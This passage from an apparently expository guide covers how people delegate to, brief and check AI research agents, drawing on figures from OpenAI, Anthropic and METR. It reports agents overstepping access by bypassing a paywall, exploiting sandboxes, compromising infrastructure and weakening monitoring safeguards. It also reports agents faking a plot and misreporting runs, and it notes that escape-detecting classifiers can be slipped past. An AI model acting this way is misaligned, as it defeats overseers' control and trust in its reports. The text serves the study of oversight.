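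Someone who guesses on 92 pairs will score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. The best model scored 1.9 standard errors above chance, which would be borderline even if it had been the only model tested. It scored clearly below the human estimate.

The human figure of 77% probably overstates how often researchers agree about proposals in general, because discussion and the confidence filter both favor pairs on which people agree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives a reference figure of only 61% for agreement between scientists on a different set of ideas. In that study, a fairly small model trained on scientists' preferences exceeded 61%, so models can learn at least some of what scientists prefer, even if general-purpose models do badly without such training.

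None of these scores measures whether the preferred proposal would have worked. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with those of papers' authors, without assuming the authors were right. It separated models that consistently preferred something else from models whose choice kept changing. An overseer should treat the two cases differently, because a consistent preference might be a good one, while an unstable choice is little better than a random one.

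Expert opinion of an idea can also change once someone carries it out. Fujimura cites a large study in which experts judged models' ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas, and a follow-up in which this advantage disappeared after people carried out the ideas. A better test of judgment would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, but that would take far more work than collecting opinions.

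Judgment matters more on open questions than on scored tasks, where human-written starting ideas did not help Anthropic's agents. Without a score to help it decide when to drop an idea, an agent may spend the whole study on a question not worth asking.

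## Research agents inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic build the models behind most of the agents described so far, and they use those agents in their own research. Their staff give agents many tasks a day but mostly decide for themselves what to study. Both companies have published figures about this, some of which are measurements and others guesses by staff. Both also sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to report that agents work well.

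### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up with the same main title in November. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so an agent could meet it and still fail often.

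Agent use rose steeply over the next two months. The October figures come from EconoTimes and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Agent use at OpenAI | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time per researcher, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |

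One in ten researchers at OpenAI uses more than $23,000 worth of AI a day, at the list prices a customer would pay. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of … research tasks*, describes this 90th percentile as researchers spending "up to" $23,000. These amounts are not what the agents cost OpenAI, and they can rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work.

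The 5.7 workdays of running time equal about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In the September report, these peaks include subagents, which are started by other agents, so a peak of four doesn't show that one person was checking four agents' work. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

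OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. OpenAI reported that several teams saw attendance fall at their office hours for researchers with technical problems, and that one team stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) instead reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours because agents now handled those problems.

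### How OpenAI graded the tasks

These tasks are requests that researchers made in the course of their work, not tasks designed as a test. OpenAI grouped them by how long a person would need. In the September report, another agent judged whether each request had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, in which the share of two-to-four-hour tasks completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

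A success rate that leaves out uncertain outcomes can differ a lot from the true rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the outcome of 40 is unclear. If agents succeed at 46% of the other 60, or about 28 tasks, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. A bug fix usually has a clear outcome, while an exploratory study often doesn't, so the September percentages probably describe engineering better than open-ended research. The same may be true of November's.

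The improvement since March doesn't show how much better the agents became, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. OpenAI gave the same warning, according to EconoTimes. For example, suppose agents always complete 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of tasks that require new designs. If debugging grows from 26% to 72% of the delegated work, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. The actual increase probably reflects both better agents and a change in the tasks they were given.

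The remaining 54% of tasks can include ones that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so they are not all failures either. OpenAI reports that agents complete 25% of complex inference coding tasks without help, which does not mean that they "fail 75%" of them, as Udinmwen writes. The difference matters because OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

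### What to delegate when success is uneven

From August 1 to October 18, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. Whether a task is worth delegating also depends on how long the result takes to check, so writing this code may still be worth delegating despite the lower success rate.

Let *T* be the time a person would need to do the task, *c* the time needed to brief the agent and check its work, and *p* the probability that the agent succeeds. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average. This is less than *T* whenever

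*p* > *c* / *T*

For a three-hour task with half an hour of briefing and checking, delegation saves time if the agent succeeds in more than 17% of attempts, so even the inference code is worth delegating. If briefing and checking take an hour, the threshold rises to 33%, which rules out delegating the inference code but not the monitoring. The calculation assumes that the overseer recognizes every failure. If an agent misses a fault in a training run and nobody notices, the company can lose days of computing, so automatic alarms for the most expensive faults are worth keeping even at a 79% success rate.

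OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly but have reservations. Asked a hypothetical question in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they discussed, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, the agents' contribution to ideas is growing, though interviews can't show whether people would have had the same ideas without Codex.

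### Anthropic's engineers direct and review

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

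Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if researchers produce eight times as much code, coding agents have still more than doubled their total output. This argument depends on each line being as good as before and the code being no wordier, which is hard to check from outside. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree.

Staff estimates point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

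Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model grades the sessions and counts one as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. The 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person.

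One task in this group began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. Claude tried one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two to three days. The task was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but the result was easy to check because the jobs would either crash again or run.

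Reviewing has become a bottleneck, as it did for Kitano and colleagues. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and an agent makes it eight times as fast, the same work takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 as long, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's speed, and the gain is smaller if there is more code to review.

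In response, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site and missed the rest. Catching a third is still useful because people had missed those bugs. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude objects to correct code, which an overseer would need to know to judge how much time the reviews save.

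### Whether the agent or the researcher picks the better next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could have redirected an investigation better than the researcher did. It chose 129 moments from real sessions between January and March when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw the work up to each point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

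These moments favored the models because Anthropic had chosen ones where the researcher made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat that choice only about 20% of the time. An overseer who routinely followed the agent's advice would therefore give up many good decisions. Asking for a suggestion when an investigation has stalled seems more sensible. Even then, the overseer doesn't know, as Anthropic did, whether the last decision was a mistake.

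### METR's assessment of the acceleration

None of this shows how much faster Anthropic's research is progressing overall. METR tried to estimate that between August 12 and October 29, using Anthropic's internal data, about 15 interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

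Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the evidence. In the main measurement, an index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

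METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It also found that AI working entirely by itself can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The assessment is decent evidence that agents speed up research at a company with expert staff and a lot of computing power. It doesn't show which ways of managing them helped, or whether a smaller laboratory would get the same benefit.

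Outsiders can't check the central conclusion and have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster, is plausible. The redacted material included measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful to someone deciding where to put human attention. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

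Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models can argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included.

Company statements can also leave out uncertainty that the company recognizes in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "about two" would have given readers a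 more accurate impression.

### Deciding what an agent may reach

An agent that runs experiments needs access to computers, data and often the web, and each kind of access lets it do things nobody intended. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, both during evaluations and in internal use. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but not for ordinary internal use, where some of the actions had happened.

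A case that Bot Mutiny summarizes from Axios shows how this can happen in ordinary research. During an internal statistics project, Claude wanted vote counts from the US state of Georgia that were behind a paywall. Without being asked, it requested an access token and got around the paywall. Anthropic says Claude obtained only aggregate counts and did not reach any voter registration system or individual records. If a brief doesn't specify where the data should come from, the agent has to decide what to do about a fee. A list of approved websites might not have helped if it had included the state's site, but having a person obtain the data first would have avoided the problem.

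Removing access is more reliable, but Anthropic also uses software that examines actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. The overseer can then intervene before any damage occurs, but only if the classifier recognizes the action, and a request that gets around a paywall may look much like any other web request. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations and found several incorrectly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none led to a breach of an outside system.

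On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provided isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Agents can make this kind of change if they can edit the software that monitors them, so an overseer should keep that software where the agents have no write access.

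Restrictions delay research, though the one public measurement of their effect is incomplete. On August 7 OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure environments because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the graphics processor capacity assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures don't measure the value of the delayed Astra experiments.

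For some research, live internet access may be easy to replace. Chen and colleagues' agents did at least as well without the internet when given a literature survey prepared in advance, although each setup was run only once. An overseer can also collect papers and datasets in advance and give the agent copies. That takes more work before the run, and the agent can't look up anything the overseer forgot to include.

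## How to divide the work and write the brief

Besides deciding what an agent is allowed to access, an overseer has to decide which part of the research to hand over and how much detail to put in the brief. In the documented cases, some overseers found that planning the work in detail helped, while others got better results from a sentence or two.

### Steps, questions and directions

Schwartz divided his calculation by **steps**. His 102 tasks followed the order of the derivation, and most needed the results of earlier ones. Dividing work this way suits projects where someone already knows the steps, such as repeating a published analysis on new data. But an early error can affect every later step, as Schwartz's wrong central formula did.

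The spam example used three **questions** instead. This suits a project that may not be worth finishing, because any one of the answers could be reason enough to stop. An overseer who stops halfway still has some answers, whereas half a derivation is usually worth little.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent the same question but a different starting direction. This makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work and the overseer can compare the results using a common score. Without one, the overseer has to judge between nine different answers.

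The evidence for assigning directions is mixed, since Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human-written starting ideas. In two extra runs, they tried another way to keep agents from all doing the same thing. An agent could train a model only if a judge with web search rated its proposed method surprising enough compared with published work. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. But in the separate Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, while the novel method for sycophancy was worse. An overseer can therefore force variety, but more variety doesn't reliably give a better result.

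### Why detailed structure helped some agents and hurt others

In his essay for Anthropic, Schwartz calls his task plan and its files "enormously helpful". Zimmer and colleagues write that the more detailed the instructions, the better. But Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than without one.

One possible explanation is that newer models need less help. Schwartz used Claude Opus 4.5, which he says could handle only small steps and easily lost direction, while Wen's team used Opus 4.6. An engineer at Anthropic saw a similar change when agents built whole applications from a prompt of a few sentences. The engineer had Opus 4.5 work in "sprints", one feature at a time, but removed the sprints for Opus 4.6, which still worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept a separate planning agent, because without one the builder started coding at once and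 produced an application with fewer features.

This is the best evidence for the explanation, but the two models built different applications (a game maker and a music program), and the engineer reports no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints. Newer models can still benefit from stages. In the fly benchmark, agents running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed the required file format more reliably when they received their instructions one stage at a time.

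The difference could also come from having a score. Wen's agents had one, so they could soon find out whether a detour had helped, while Schwartz's agent depended on him to notice when it went wrong. But the agent in the Zuse optimizer study also had a score, and its overseers credit the rules. They didn't run the agent without the rules, so the score may have mattered more than they thought.

The groups may also mean different things by "structure". Most of the ten Zuse rules concern conduct, while Wen's finding concerns the sequence of work, so both could be right. Chen and colleagues also combined strict rules about data with a free choice of method. But the distinction isn't clean, because the Zuse framework also has an eight-step loop much like the workflow Wen's team dropped, and Chen's agents had to write a paper and get approval before every training run. Neither group tested its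 conduct rules without the required steps.

I suspect it matters more whether the agent can change the plan when it learns something. Wen and colleagues tried rigid steps that did not allow this, whereas Schwartz let Claude rewrite later sections of the plan. The Zuse loop governs each experiment but leaves the choice of the next one open. Zimmer and colleagues asked their agent to prove a limit on how fast a standard optimization algorithm converges. The agent tried to extend one published technique, found that it relied on a property the new problem lacked, recorded the failure and switched to another technique. It then proved the result for all but one range of cases.

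Besides putting tasks in order, Schwartz's plan gave Claude a set of files where it could look up earlier results, and he credits these files for much of the benefit. The details that Zimmer's group recommends are also mostly information about the problem, whereas the detailed ideas that did badly in Wen's development runs were instructions about what to try.

The existing evidence can't clearly separate these explanations. Only Wen's team compared agents with and without a workflow, in development runs that it never repeated at full scale. A proper test would keep the model, task and rules of conduct the same, and vary whether the order of work is prescribed and whether the score is visible.

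Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to specify the results and the rules of conduct, and to prescribe the order of work only where one part needs another's output. The planning agent in the Anthropic project, for example, described what the application should do but left out most technical details, because the engineer worried that a mistake in them would spread to everything built on top. An overseer can find out what structure a new model still needs by removing one piece at a time. The engineer first removed many pieces at once, got worse results and couldn't tell which pieces had mattered.

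### Dividing until someone can verify each part

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, gives a rule for how small the parts should be, called "contract-first decomposition". Whoever delegates a task should first have a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, they should keep dividing the task until every part has a workable check, such as a software test or a formal proof. The delegator and the agent should also agree in advance on roles, resource limits and how often the agent reports progress.

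Similarly, before each sprint, the Anthropic engineer's builder agent proposed what it would make and how to test it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal until they agreed on what "done" meant. One sprint, for the game maker's level editor, had 27 criteria. In the spam project, "find out whether the filter works" is too vague to verify. "Train these two groups of classifiers and measure their accuracy on these messages" is much better because the overseer can recompute the accuracy and inspect the training settings.

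Each time you divide the work, you add a brief to write and a result to check. Tomašev and colleagues concede that for short, routine tasks this overhead can exceed the value of delegating. They also cite open-ended research as work that is hard to verify and needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

A more serious problem is that every part can pass its check while the whole is wrong. Before using separate planning and testing agents, the engineer had a single agent build the game maker. It had its editors, and the characters appeared on screen, but nothing responded to the controls because the code connecting the characters to the running game was broken. Someone who checked each editor separately could easily have approved them all.

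In research, an argument often connects the separate results, and an argument is harder to test than code. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion if people misjudge how the uncertainties in those results are related. Suppose three experiments favor a new training method, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are misleading is 1 in 1,000. But if the only likely error is a fault in a test set that all three share, the chance is 1 in 10. The 10% figure is correct for each experiment in both cases, so checking the experiments one at a time won't show how strong the combined evidence is.

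Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that dividing a hard question into easier ones is enough. They are writing about whether an advanced AI system is safe, where an error may become apparent only after release. Most research offers more chances to correct errors, but their point about judgment applies widely. An agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply, even if the task looks purely technical.

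In the Google Cloud article *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) accept that some parts of the work will always need a subjective assessment, and suggest that human time is best spent on these parts. Combining the results is often one of them. An overseer can prepare for it by writing down, before any results arrive, which combination of answers would support which conclusion. In the spam project, for example, a gain would count in favor of the filter only if discarding the same number of messages at random did not produce the same gain.

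### Which part to do first

People often start with the easy parts of a project. If the hard part turns out to be impossible, they have wasted the earlier work. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time.

Suppose a project needs both A and B to succeed. A takes 10 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while B takes 5 hours and has a 30% chance. If A comes first, the project always uses 10 hours and has a 90% chance of using 5 more, so the expected time is 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 hours. If B comes first, the expected time is 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 hours. The chance that both succeed is 27% in either order, but starting with B saves 6.5 hours on average because B usually fails, and A can then be skipped.

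The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let *T* be the time a part takes and *p* its chance of success. Starting with A is better when

*T*(A) + *p*(A) × *T*(B) < *T*(B) + *p*(B) × *T*(A)

Collecting the terms for each part gives

(1 − *p*(A)) / *T*(A) > (1 − *p*(B)) / *T*(B)

So the part with the higher chance of failure per hour should come first. Here that part is B, at 0.7/5 = 0.14, compared with 0.1/10 = 0.01 for A.

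The rule avoids comparing every possible order, which Steinhardt warns becomes impractical with more than two parts. Swapping two neighboring parts doesn't change the expected time spent on the parts before or after them, so one can keep swapping neighbors until the failure rates run from highest to lowest. This assumes that the parts are independent, can go in any order, and must all succeed, and that a failure shows only when a part is finished.

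If a failure can show at any moment, the rate becomes −ln(*p*)/*T*, which can reverse a close decision. For example, a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success goes before a four-hour task with a 40% chance under the simple rule, but after it under the logarithmic one. Since the probabilities are guesses, only large differences matter much, such as the factor of 14 between A and B.

A quick test of B can save even more time. Suppose a one-hour test would catch 80% of the cases in which B fails, and would never reject a B that works. It would end the project 56% of the time, so the expected total would be 1 + 0.44 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.2 hours. Another option is to replace a difficult component with a version that takes a shortcut unavailable in real use, for instance by using the correct answers. If the project fails even with that version, there is no need to build the real one.

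But small tests can mislead. Zimmer and colleagues tell their agents to use small runs only for finding bugs. In their pruning project, several extensions did nothing for small models but brought gains of 7–11% on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Testing an assumption directly is safer than shrinking the whole experiment. For example, reading 200 discarded messages shows whether a filter finds wrong labels, while training on a tenth of the data might hide a real gain. A failed attempt also rules out only one way of implementing an idea, so the agent should find out why it failed before anyone drops the idea.

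When agents are cheap, it can make sense to run A and B at the same time. If the overseer stops A as soon as B fails, the expected wait falls from 8 hours to 6.5, and the expected work rises from 8 agent-hours to 11.5. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, the extra 3.5 agent-hours cost $77. That is often worth paying to save an average of an hour and a half, and whenever B succeeds, the project finishes in 10 hours instead of 15.

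Several agents can also attempt B in different ways. If three independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, which probably lowers the real figure and is a good reason to assign them different directions. The overseer also needs a way to recognize which attempt worked.

The ordering rule still applies to checking, even when it no longer matters for running, because the person's time is still scarce. Suppose A's result takes two hours to check and B's takes half an hour, with the same chances of passing as before. Checking B first takes 1.1 hours on average, and checking A first takes 2.45. Schwartz's derivation largely fixed the order of his tasks, but he could choose what to check. The central formula was in the third of seven stages, and spending hours checking it could have prevented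 errors in the four later stages.

Steinhardt's only evidence is from his own work, where he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and then finished a project about every four months. He says other changes helped too. The arithmetic still holds if the estimates are roughly right.

### A model brief

Chen and colleagues published the template for their agents' briefs, which has five parts: the behavior to fix, the scoring, the benchmarks, a note that a hidden test will follow, and the rules. The brief on hallucination, for example, requires the model to state only what its source supports "while staying useful". It also includes a warning that refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim won't raise the score. For each benchmark, it lists the untrained model's result and a one-line hint about how to improve it. These details are useful because they give the agent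 a baseline and rule out some easy ways to look good.

A brief for a single project also needs to explain why the question matters and when to stop. The brief below continues the spam example, in which the overseer wants to test a more cautious filter.

| Part | Instructions to the agent | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the classifier gain at least 0.3 points of accuracy when it trains only on messages that pass a cautious filter? | The overseer decides what counts as a useful gain before seeing any results. |
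| Reason | We retrain the classifier every month and want to know whether to add a filter. The last one gained 0.2 points, and 140 of the 200 discarded messages I read had correct labels. | The agent can make better choices where the brief gives no instruction, and it knows what has already failed. |
| Fixed evaluation | Before filtering, set aside the 20,000 validation messages on my list. Train 20 classifiers with the filter and 20 without, using the same 20 seeds and the supplied settings. Measure accuracy on all 20,000 messages. I will run the final test on messages you cannot open. | The agent can't repeat the earlier mistake of filtering the test messages without breaking an explicit instruction. It also can't tune the filter to the final test. |
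| Limits | Use one graphics processor for at most 24 hours. Use only the files in the project folder. | Forty runs of half an hour take 20 hours. The sandbox should enforce both limits. |
| Discretion | Choose how the filter recognizes wrong labels and how strict it is, using only the training messages. Keep the classifier, its settings and the evaluation as they are. | The agent has freedom where a new idea could help, but not where a change could make the comparison unfair. |
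| Stopping conditions | Before training, save 200 randomly chosen discarded messages and wait. Continue if I find at least 140 wrong labels. Stop if the unfiltered classifiers average more than one point above or below 91.0%, or if three attempts fail to fix a crash. | An hour of reading may save 20 hours of training. An unexpected baseline often means that something is wrong with the setup. |
| Report | Give the answer, both averages and the variation between seeds. Name the run behind every number. List every filter you tried, every assumption you made and every planned run you left out. A well-supported "no" is a good result. | Other agents have attached real numbers to the wrong experiment and cut planned work without saying so. |

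The number of runs needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error of the difference between two independent groups of *n* runs is 0.3 × √(2/*n*). With the five runs per group in the original brief, the standard error is 0.19 points, so a true gain of 0.3 points could easily look like noise. With 20 runs per group, it falls to 0.095 points, and the same gain is about three standard errors.

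How much discretion to allow an agent also depends on how long each attempt takes and how much it costs. When Chen and colleagues had an agent work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they let it create training data but not invent new training methods, so that each attempt would be quick and cheap. In the spam project, an overseer with less computing time could fix the type of filter and let the agent choose only how strict it is.

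Some projects need an eighth part that lists their conventions, such as units, signs and definitions. Schwartz reports in his Anthropic essay that Claude kept returning to textbook conventions even after he had it write down the ones he wanted. The overseer should therefore ask the agent to restate the conventions in its report, and should compare them with the code.

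## How to check results and when to redirect

Checking is faster if the brief requires the agent to identify the run that produced each number, but the overseer still has to choose which checks to do. Checks take anywhere from minutes to days, and each one misses certain kinds of error completely.

### An order of checks

The table lists five checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are guesses for a project the size of the spam filter.

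| Check | How to do it | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run happen? | Compare the original plan with the logs and saved files | Minutes | Missing runs, false claims of finished work | Any fault in a run that did happen |
| Does the code match the report? | Read the code, or have a second model compare the two | Up to an hour | A method other than the one in the report, as in the fly case | A mistake that is in both |
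| Do known cases come out right? | Run the code on a small example with a known answer | Up to an hour | Wrong formulas, units and frame numbers | Errors that have no effect in that example |
| Does the result survive fresh data? | Test the final version once on data nobody used to choose it | Hours | Memorized answers, best-of-many bias | A shortcut that also works on the new data |
| Can someone else reproduce it? | A colleague repeats the work from the written description | Days | Hidden assumptions, steps missing from the report | Errors the colleague would make too |

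Checks, like the parts of a project, can be ordered by their chance of failure per hour, because an overseer can send back a result that fails one check without doing the rest. Suppose comparing the plan with the logs takes five minutes and exposes a fault in 5% of results, while a reproduction takes 16 hours and exposes a fault in 20%. The comparison finds 0.6 faults per hour and the reproduction 0.0125, so the comparison should come first even though it exposes faults in fewer results.

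A known case used as a test should avoid values such as 0 and 1, which can make different formulas give the same result. Claude's simplified formula passed Schwartz's test only because one factor equaled 1. Looking at the finished plot is not a reliable check, because the plot Claude faked for Schwartz looked much like the correct one.

Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can confirm a result, with formal proof at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments, and with human judgment and a model's opinion near the bottom. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. Physical experiments can mislead too. A robotic laboratory reported making dozens of new compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

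### What a second check adds

Suppose 20 of 100 results are flawed and a check catches 70% of the flawed ones, leaving 6. If a second, equally strong check has misses unrelated to the first's, it catches 70% of those 6 and leaves 1.8. But if it tends to miss the same flaws and catches only a fifth of the 6, it leaves 4.8. Assuming neither check rejects good results, the second check reduces the flawed share of accepted results from 7% to 2.2% when the misses are unrelated, but only to 5.7% when they overlap this much.

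Using a second language model as the reviewer is often closer to the second case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two replies is better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

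The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

If two checks each miss 30% of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss a share of 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*. With the same correlation of 0.56, about 4.2 of the 20 flaws get past both. The second check that caught only a fifth of the flaws the first one missed corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.56 comes from judging replies, which is different from finding flaws in research.

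Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference. Both found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models scored higher than one of a mixed group of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%). A different type of judge may not be independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

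*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Claude. Song also discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and could not verify the other records of Claude's reviews.

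Agreement between similar reviewers can also be falsely reassuring. You can estimate the total number of flaws by multiplying the numbers two reviewers found and dividing by the number they found in common. If there are 20 flaws and two independent reviewers each find 14, they should have about 9.8 in common, and the estimate is 14 × 14 / 9.8 = 20. If the reviewers are similar, the second might still find 14 but catch only a fifth of the 6 that the first missed. They then have 12.8 in common, and the estimate falls to 15.3. Together they have found 15.2, so almost no flaws seem to be left, but 4.8 remain.

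An overseer who already has one model's review will usually gain more from a different kind of check, such as a test on fresh data or on a case with a known answer, than from another model's review.

### Human approval at three points

Ordinary software can also take over steps that agents tend to get wrong, and a person can approve the important decisions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested both measures in social science. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced studies from three modern health datasets and a population register from Qing-dynasty China.

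In 100 runs, the agents did everything, including writing the code that prepared the data and estimated the effects. In another 100, fixed programs did those two jobs, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for separating cause from correlation, and the final paper. Three experts, who did not know which version they were reading, found at least one critical failure in 72 of the unsupervised runs and 16 of the supervised ones. The difference was largest (88% against 16%) for the Qing register, which was probably the least covered in the model's training data.

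This comparison makes the supervised version look too good, because it did not count a study as a failure if the person refused to approve it. The experts found the strategy for identifying causes unconvincing in 35 of the supervised runs, so at least 19 of those were not counted, presumably because the person had stopped them. Stopping a bad study is valuable, but an overseer who needs usable results would still count it as a failure, so for them the comparison is at least 35 against 72.

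A smaller experiment tested the two measures separately, with 20 runs of each version.
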